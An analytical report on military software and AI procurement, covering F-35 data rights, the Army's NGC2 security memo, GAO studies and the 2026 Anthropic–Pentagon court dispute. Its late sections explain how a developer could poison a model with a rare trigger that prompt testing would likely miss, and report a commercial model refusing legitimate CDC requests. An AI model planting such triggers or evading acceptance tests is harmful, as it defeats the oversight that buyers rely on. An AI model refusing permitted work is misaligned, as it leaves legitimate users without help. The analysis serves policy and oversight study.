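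Other transaction agreements give the Pentagon more room to bargain because the standard data-rights clauses do not apply automatically. The parties can agree on much more access than usual or much less. The Pentagon may use these agreements for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, follow-on production. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. GAO had earlier found that these agreements risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

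The buyer may also receive no software at all. When an agency buys AI as a service, the vendor runs the model and supplies its outputs. GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 federal AI purchases and found that most of those it assessed in depth were for services. It concluded that buying a service is often better because models need continual checking and adjustment. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems also said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. But data rights apply mainly to things a supplier delivers, so a buyer of a service can do little more than query the model unless the contract grants further access. The vendor can also replace the model without the buyer installing anything.

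### The F-35's missing repair data

The F-35, a fighter aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system. The US services fly more than 800 of them. The US government financed most of the development, so by the funding test alone it should have broad rights. But government mechanics lack the data for some common repairs.

GAO's 2025 review covered the F-35, the F/A-18 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five depended on a single supplier because the Pentagon had not obtained the necessary data or the rights to use it, a problem known as "vendor lock". GAO had picked programmes with known data-rights problems, so its review cannot show how common vendor lock is. An earlier Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes is better evidence of that. Half of those that responded had gaps in data or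 rights that hindered competition or maintenance by government staff, and most of those programmes could not close them.

The gaps affect corrosion treatment on the F-35. Maintainers told GAO that they cannot make significant corrosion repairs without contractors, and that there are too few contractors. The programme also has trouble with data it has paid for. The supplier's official deliveries are fixed copies of data from its own computer systems, and they are often out of date. Officials need a separate contract to access those systems and see current data. With many AI products, too, the live version is on the vendor's computers and the buyer has a snapshot.

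The other programmes had similar difficulties with much simpler equipment. For more than a decade, F/A-18 maintainers failed to buy the data rights for a type of radio-frequency cable and took cables from grounded aircraft instead. A Littoral Combat Ship waited two and a half weeks for a manufacturer's representative to attend the repair of a crane motor, a wait that shipyard officials considered short. The Army could not get unlimited rights to the basic Stryker, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract, worth about $534 million, without competition.

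Military buyers also struggle to review the data they receive. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 data deliveries, and officials were unsure whether anyone had reviewed them all. On the F/A-18, two employees checked 5 percent of the items in each delivery and returned the whole delivery if they found an error. They rejected 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor had marked the data improperly. Such markings restrict who may see a document, so a buyer who accepts them without checking can be left unable to use rights it has already bought.

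Nobody has separated the effect of the missing technical data on the F-35's poor readiness from the effects of spare parts shortages, slow depots and late software. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The programme's recovery plan, which needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend, addresses every major problem GAO had identified except access to technical data. GAO recommended a long-term intellectual property strategy for the aircraft in 2014. The programme released one in July 2025, but in June 2026 GAO did not consider the recommendation fully implemented.

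These findings show that even a very large customer can lose bargaining power once it has chosen a supplier. Officials told GAO that a programme has the most leverage early in the purchase. The findings concern repairs, however, and a missing cable specification does not prove that the Pentagon cannot check a targeting algorithm. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's 2025 recommendations on managing data rights, but they remained open in September 2026, and GAO found no action by Congress to clarify the law.

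### What allied buyers cannot see

Foreign governments that fly the F-35 have less access than the Pentagon. Britain contributed about $2 billion to the jet's development, more than any other foreign country, and wanted to be able to operate and upgrade its aircraft without asking Washington, which British officials called "operational sovereignty". In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to do this. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced an agreement in principle that May, and Drayson signed a memorandum in December.

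The agreement did not give Britain the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner country would get it. The United States would change the software at a facility in Florida and send new versions to everyone who flew the aircraft. Britain did get a role in preparing its own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognize an enemy radar or missile system. British staff do this with Australian colleagues in a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They can therefore change much of the aircraft's data on enemies, but they can't read the program that uses it.

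Israel negotiated more freedom to modify and test its aircraft. Its version of the F-35 carries Israeli electronic-warfare and command systems that work alongside the American core software. In 2020 it also received an F-35 equipped for flight tests, which it can use to test its own weapons and equipment. As far as is publicly known, Israel does not have the core source code either, but it can examine what it has added and test how the whole aircraft behaves. For many purposes, this is more useful than having millions of lines of another country's code.

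The dispute resumed in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine and some European politicians asked whether it could also disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", and the Belgian chief of defence said it was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, replied that he did not know whether a switch existed and that Denmark could hardly take the United States' word for it. He said he regretted his part in choosing the aircraft. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that Europeans could "jailbreak" the F-35 like an iPhone if they had to, but he did not explain how.

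A secret switch is perhaps a smaller worry for buyers than the loss of support. Without spare parts, software updates and current threat data, the aircraft would become less and less useful, and buyers can see this dependence in the support arrangements without access to any code. But Jarlov was right that a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function by flying the aircraft. As with Volkswagen's engine software, the function might respond only to conditions that the tester never creates. Even reading the source code would settle the question only if Denmark could confirm that the program on its aircraft was built from that code.

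Lockheed Martin said in 2025 that it delivers all the data its customers need to sustain the F-35 under its government contracts. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's account of American mechanics who cannot repair corrosion on their own. But the company may have delivered everything the contracts required, in which case the Pentagon is largely at fault for what it ordered. Lockheed also has a commercial reason to keep control of the data, which gives its holder an advantage in winning decades of support work.

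The US government's reasons are stronger. Every additional copy of the source code gives spies another chance to steal it, and an ally's policies can change. Turkey was a partner in the programme until 2019, when the United States expelled it for buying a Russian air-defence system. If Turkey had held the source code, the United States could not have been confident of recovering every copy. A single version of the software is also cheaper to maintain, because each national variant would need its own tests. The United States could still let a few security-cleared allied engineers read the code on American premises, although even that would reveal weaknesses to more people.

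### The Army's battle network

In the second case, the buyer found serious faults in a system while it was still a prototype. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and runs applications and AI models on the data they share. It is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. In July 2025 the Army signed an 11-month other transaction agreement worth $99.6 million with a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril's partners were Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test within eight weeks.

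On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo calling for the Army to treat it as "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo and Reuters saw it too, as Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Chiulli complained about a lack of control, of visibility and of assurance:

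- The Army could not control who saw what. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- It could not see what users were doing, because the system did not log their actions. Someone could misuse classified information without leaving a trace.
- In Chiulli's words, "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". The network hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

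Chiulli thought it likely that an adversary could get into the platform and stay there undetected. He also blamed the Army's own procedures. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli as writing that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process for it.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even if the network as a whole was insecure, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in a statement that the memo had helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril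 and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. He told Reuters in an interview that the companies had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

The Army later described a more regular process. The official in charge of modernizing command systems told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Cybersecurity teams keep scanning the software while it is in use, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences alongside its field tests. This process directly addresses Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications, but the evidence that it works comes from the Army and its suppliers, and no outside body has published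 a second assessment to compare with the memo.

### How much of this was due to closure

Most of what Chiulli described was ordinary for a rushed prototype, since developers often build the main functions first and add detailed permissions later. An open-source network with no access controls would have been just as unsafe, and no one would have needed to read the source code to notice that a private could open a general's files.

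The published passages give little sign that proprietary secrecy was behind the complaint that the Army could not verify the software. Chiulli did not write in any of them that a company had refused to show its code. The Army had let applications onto the network before assessing them. Someone had evidently scanned at least one of them closely enough to count 25 serious flaws. The repairs took days or weeks, which suggests that the Army did not first have to obtain new data rights from its suppliers.

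The missing logs were a flaw in the prototype, but they prevented inspection just as secrecy would have. If a commander had used the September 2025 version to direct artillery and a shell had hit the wrong building, an investigator could not have found out who had opened which data, even with every clearance and the supplier's cooperation, because no record existed. A contractual right to logs helps the buyer only if the contract also requires the supplier to create them.

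Closure did limit what the public could learn. The Army had not published the memo, so people outside government learned of it from a leak. They have seen only selected passages and a set of replies, so they cannot easily judge how complete the repairs were.

Closed-source software may matter more to the Army now that it has largely chosen its supplier. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, the part of the network that lets applications and weapons exchange information. The layer will use Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry software, along with tools from a smaller firm, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which had tested a rival version with another Army division for nearly a year, will help install Anduril's. The Army bought the layer under a ten-year enterprise agreement with Anduril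 worth up to $20 billion, as Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reported.

In July the Army tested the network in a large exercise in the Mojave Desert and declared it ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division testing it, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Some hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reported an October contract to extend the network to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. GAO's *Army Modernization* found that the Army lacked the information to evaluate whether the network could scale and whether the Army could afford it.

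Anduril argues that a common layer protects the Army from dependence on one supplier. When it announced the October contract, it said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that more than 60 companies contribute to the network and that the Army gave nine of them a total of $93.6 million for applications in October. The argument has some force, because a common layer should make it easier to replace a bad application, but replacing the layer itself would be much harder once every division's applications depend on it. The Army's June announcement gave each company's role but did not mention what rights the Army has to examine Lattice or Foundry, or to move its data and applications to another product.

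Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, has said that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than moving too fast. The network's history partly supports him, because the Army found and repaired many flaws early by giving soldiers an unfinished product. But speed helps only with flaws the supplier can repair later. If the Army left inspection rights out of the contract, it will have to bargain for them with a company it can no longer easily replace.

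### Thirteen AI purchases

GAO's April 2026 study allows a comparison between the Army's experience and other agencies'. Its 13 cases came from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how often a problem occurs. But officials at all the agencies it interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, named the same six difficulties: finding experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow procurement, writing requirements, testing, and working out the price.

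The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provides the clearest example of lost access. It used generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the system through an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. For another system, used to assess storm damage from aerial photographs, FEMA had not bought the right to share its outputs with other federal agencies and the states. FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026.

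The damage model also had the weaknesses that outside testing found in a sepsis alarm. FEMA's staff noticed that it had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document these problems. Staff in another region using the same contract could therefore have run into the same errors without warning, for reasons unrelated to the supplier's secrecy.

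The Army wanted AI to help find targets for the XM-30, a planned infantry fighting vehicle with a small crew. It received proposals to license the software for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials calculated that this would cost more than $500 million a year (implying a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles), on top of the cost of the vehicles themselves. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper kind of licence. It could refuse because it had not yet committed itself, whereas the Stryker programme already had its vehicles and had much less choice about paying the manufacturer for support.

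GAO does not report whether the XM-30 price included any right to inspect the model. The case is evidence of what permission to use a closed system costs, and a buyer should expect to pay more for permission to inspect it.

In several other cases, the agency had not specified what it wanted. Officials in charge of the intelligence system Maven told GAO that early contracts had lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors to account. Staff at Veterans Affairs lacked the technical knowledge to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. Toh and Ayoub ask whether the Pentagon can obtain enough data about proprietary systems to check them properly, and the FEMA cases show that this concern is reasonable. But Toh and Ayoub emphasize suppliers' ownership of the systems, while much of GAO's evidence points to buyers who were in a hurry or short of experts, and who would have learned little from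 the source code.

### Terms a buyer can ask for

A contract can cover much of what the standard categories leave out. The most useful terms for a military AI system concern testing, records, continuity and updates.

| Term | What it secures | What it costs, and where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | The buyer can run its own cases, before and after the award, and publish or share the results within government | Test ranges, computing time and expert staff; query access may miss rare or hidden faults |
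| Logs | A record of the software version, inputs, outputs and user actions | Storage and security; the logs become a target for spies, and the buyer needs its own copy |
| Code escrow | A third party keeps the source code and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt | Fees and regular checks that the copy is complete; it normally gives no right to read the code before then |
| Retesting after updates | A changed model cannot go into use on the strength of an old test | Delay, and a new set of trials for every important change |

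Source code held in escrow will not reproduce an AI model without the model's weights, which may not run without the surrounding software. A buyer who might have to retrain the model also needs the training data, which the supplier may not own. Even a complete deposit mainly protects the buyer against losing the supplier. For an audit, the buyer needs a separate clause that lets its experts inspect the material while the supplier is still in business.

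Retesting can become the largest expense. If a supplier changed its model every two weeks and a strict buyer repeated the 299 failure-free trials behind a claimed failure rate below 1 percent each time, the buyer would run 7,774 trials a year. Few test offices could do this with live exercises. Test offices could instead freeze the version used in combat, retest fully only when the model itself changes, or accept weaker evidence for small updates. About a month after the 2025 memo, Garciga told Reuters that the Army could soon give Palantir's cloud service a standing authorization, letting the company deploy updates faster. Quick deployment makes sense for security fixes, which are dangerous to delay, but is riskier for changes to a model that proposes targets.

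Two programmes in GAO's weapons review show how to get better terms. When the Army bought a new gun system for the Stryker, it rated bidders higher if they offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete technical package for the gun and its integration with the vehicle. The Navy used its last order of F/A-18s to negotiate a full package for that aircraft. The government may share some of the data freely and some only under conditions. The manufacturer at first allowed only a few officials to view 20 sensitive specifications, and only when they needed to. A similar arrangement could work for source code or training records.

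A buyer should limit what it demands. GAO warns that asking for more rights than a programme needs can raise its costs or drive companies away. In the Pentagon's survey, nearly half of the programmes said that suppliers' proposed prices for data, software or licences were not fair and reasonable. A buyer can save money by paying only for the evidence it will use. For a target-recognition system, that would usually mean the origin and labelling of the training data, realistic tests and good logs. The buyer would usually seek access to the weights only if these left a serious question open.

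The main US guidance on such terms is M-25-22, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB tells agencies to invite proposals that offer clear licences, transparent prices and a way to move data and models to another vendor. Contracts should cover intellectual property, the use of government data, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. OMB encourages agencies to test products before buying them and says agencies should be able to monitor the products regularly afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that resembles real conditions and that the vendor can't see, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. GAO's list of actions from the memorandum doesn't mention logs or code escrow by name.

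The memorandum would have helped FEMA if it had existed when the agency wrote its contracts, but an agency that uses an older contract to save time may still be unable to add the terms. GAO also found that none of the four buying agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, so one office may never learn of a good clause that another has used. A more basic problem for weapons buyers is that OMB excluded AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for commanding forces and equipment integral to a weapon. Both the F-35 and the Army's battle network are in this category, so their buyers may copy OMB's terms but do not have to.

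## Supplier and military user out of each other's sight: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can also limit what the buyer does with a model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went to court after failing to agree on two such limits. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could change or withdraw a model on which military operations depended. Anthropic replied that it could neither see nor control Claude once the model ran on a classified network. The Pentagon did not know how Anthropic had trained Claude, and Anthropic did not know what the Pentagon was using it for.

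### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, described what followed in her August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic received one of the Pentagon's agreements worth up to $200 million.

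Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the model itself would pick a target and launch a strike.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

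Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut it out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

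The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider ban. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

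### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and each sends legal challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
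| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked agencies from carrying out the president's order, but stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

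Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Under the 2010 law, the Pentagon had to identify a risk that an adversary would sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought Congress meant covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Katsas could therefore rely on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped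 the model from doing what government users asked.

Lin described one such incident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a supplier's safety training can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different users.

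After Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. That was true under the 2018 law, because Lin had ruled only on the designation under the 2010 law. The September decision then upheld the exclusion. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

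### Who controls the model after delivery

In his March assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". This fear would be reasonable if the AI were bought as a service and ran on the vendor's computers. But Anthropic hands a copy of Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then has no connection to it.

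| | Anthropic | The Pentagon, its contractors and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the running model | Supplies a copy, then cannot reach it | Host and run the copy |
| New versions | Trains them | Test, approve and install them |
| Prompts, and the risk scores a built-in monitor gives them | Cannot see either | Run the system that produces both |
| Training data and methods | Holds them | Know what Anthropic discloses |

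Most of this comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business and has an interest in the outcome. The Pentagon did not contradict the statement, though it was well placed to do so because the model runs on its networks. At a hearing on March 24, a government lawyer conceded that there was no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, S&P Global reported. He said an audit was under way. By August the government had not told Lin of any wrongdoing found in the audit.

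Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The delivered model cannot drift in this way, because its weights are fixed and it does not learn from use. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to install it. A fixed model can still perform worse when conditions no longer match its training data (distribution shift), for instance when an enemy adopts new equipment. A buyer who refuses all updates makes this problem worse.

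The Pentagon's concern about dependence is therefore stronger for future models. Anthropic cannot switch off the copy it has delivered, but it can decline to supply the next one. An army that had built its planning software around Claude would then be left with an ageing model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklist in court arguments* reports that Katsas made this point at the May hearing, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different". Foreign buyers of the F-35 depend on the United States in much the same way.

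Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His help would have made the switch easier, though it might still have been hard. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites media reports that the military now relies more on OpenAI's models but is struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. The president's six-month period had ended in August.

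### Whether tests could reveal sabotage

The government changed its argument during the litigation. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin treated the change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The later argument is technically stronger, though, because Anthropic does control how it trains each new model.

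To poison a model, a developer would train it to behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a date or the name of a country. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a vulnerability.

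That was enough to decide the legal point, but it does not show that the tests would catch a poisoned model. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 realistic prompts. A test with 10,000 prompts would have less than a 10 percent chance of including it. The testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance, and they would also have to recognize the bad answer. A developer could choose a much rarer trigger. The developer would not see how the military uses the model, so it would have difficulty targeting a particular operation but could easily target a date.

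Lin described only tests with prompts. Testers with inside access would have a better chance of finding a hidden trigger. The Pentagon's contractors host a copy of the weights, but hosting a model does not by itself give anyone the right to examine its internals. A buyer who didn't train the model would probably gain more from that right, or from confidential access to the training records, than from another round of prompts.

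The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was about trust. Sharon Swingle, who represented the government in Washington, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations and a "very real prospect of new red lines". A buyer that cannot fully inspect a product can fairly consider the supplier's motives, and governments vet contractors for this reason. But the evidence of bad motives was thin. A company that planned to sabotage its model would have had reason to sign the contract quietly. Anthropic instead published its objections and offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented from the September decision, said at the hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

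The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Katsas reasoned similarly about the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. If Claude refuses a commander's request during an operation, the commander is in trouble whatever the developer's motives.

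But ordinary refusals are much easier to find than hidden triggers. The Pentagon can try a new version on its planned tasks, count the refusals and reject the version if there are too many. The tests it already runs therefore address Katsas's concern better than they address the fear of poisoning. They would still miss refusals of tasks that nobody thought to try. They also cannot settle a disagreement over what the contract permits. Katsas relied partly on such a disagreement, which concerned the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

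In principle, the Pentagon had milder options. It could have stopped buying Claude, kept using a version it had already tested while it looked for a replacement, or demanded deeper access to new versions. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. Swingle told the appeals court that the Pentagon chose the designation because it had to act quickly.

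### Limits that the supplier cannot check

Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, which helped it in court but also weakens the two restrictions it fought to keep. According to the Northern District of California ruling, the restrictions are purely contractual and Anthropic cannot enforce them technologically. If a Pentagon office used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company would have to find out from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. The monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Amodei's ignorance of what Claude did in the Iran war is consistent with this lack of access.

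A supplier in this position can ask questions, and Anthropic did. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a company that supplied software for the operation. It is unclear from the record whether the executive's doubts concerned law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael nevertheless listed the episode among his reasons for calling the company a threat. If asking a contractor how it uses a model counts as hostility, suppliers lose one of the few ways to learn whether a customer is keeping its promises.

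The Pentagon says the dispute is about who commands military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the April decision, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the military needed "full access" to models in its sensitive systems and that authority over operations did not belong to "a tech company", MeriTalk reported. As an example, Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

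Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits, and the call Michael described was a way to get an exception to a limit. But Michael's objection to the procedure is sound, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The two sides could have written exceptions into the contract, but only for emergencies they could foresee.

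Anthropic presented its limits as technical advice as well as a matter of principle. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not give Americans enough protection.

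The reliability argument is the stronger basis for a supplier's restriction, because the developer knows more than the buyer about how its model fails. A limit based on reliability should probably be temporary and tied to test results. The surveillance limit depends more on a political judgment, and the Pentagon has a good case that elected officials should make it. Anthropic would presumably answer that they have not done so, and that a company need not sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong. Lin and the government's lawyers agreed that the Pentagon could respond to such a refusal by buying from someone else.

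A contractual limit still has some use when the supplier cannot check whether it is followed. Contractors that run Claude for the Pentagon also accept the usage policy, so their lawyers have a reason to object to a forbidden project. An employee who reports a violation can point to a written rule, and if the violation comes to light, the supplier has grounds to end the contract. These safeguards all depend on someone inside the secret system being willing to speak up.

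Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse the forbidden tasks. Because this limit would be part of the model's weights, it would work even on a network Anthropic cannot see. Claude would sometimes make mistakes, though, because a prompt often doesn't show whether surveillance is lawful or whether a human will approve a strike. The D.C. Circuit also accepted this kind of restriction as grounds for excluding a supplier. As long as the September ruling stands, a company that wants to restrict military use can either set a written limit it cannot enforce or build one into the model and risk losing the Pentagon as a customer.

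### The suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Other companies took the business. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just replaced his company. In May 2026, the Pentagon made deals with eight companies for its classified networks. Hegseth's January order requires such contracts to permit any lawful use. Toh and Mullins write that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

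An added safety layer raises the same difficulty as Claude's built-in restrictions. If the layer can block requests, the Pentagon depends on a supplier's judgment about what to block. If it can only record them, its value depends on who reads the records. A supplier with no access to a classified network won't see those records unless the contract provides for it.

The new agreements make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. If a supplier withdraws, the military can turn to another, unless the military's software is built too closely around one model. But the Pentagon cannot learn from an "any lawful use" clause how a supplier trained its model or whether the model contains a hidden trigger. The supplier gives up the right to object to lawful uses and still cannot see unlawful ones. Pentagon lawyers will usually decide which uses are lawful, often in secret.

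### Lawyers on making military policy by contract

Michael concluded that the military's rules and policies cannot be "in the hands of one private company". Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, and Mullins share a similar worry but reach a different conclusion. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI, and so has limited capacity to oversee the models and data that guide its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise and take back key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems, while still buying commercial products where they make sense. They acknowledge that this would be slow and expensive. But it would do more than a usage clause to help the Pentagon judge a model it did not train.

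Other criticism concerns the precedent for contractors. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, on a Yale administrative law site, pointed out that the Pentagon did more than wind down its relationship with Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association, has a stake because it represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

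The ruling is narrower than that in one respect, because Katsas relied on restrictions inside the product and on a real dispute about its use. Still, many software suppliers have some restrictions in their products, and a cautious supplier may now decide not to propose limits or ask questions. This is relevant to Patel's doubt that technology companies will act as a check on the executive. Anthropic did act as one, but it lost its Pentagon business, and its competitors supplied what it had refused to provide.

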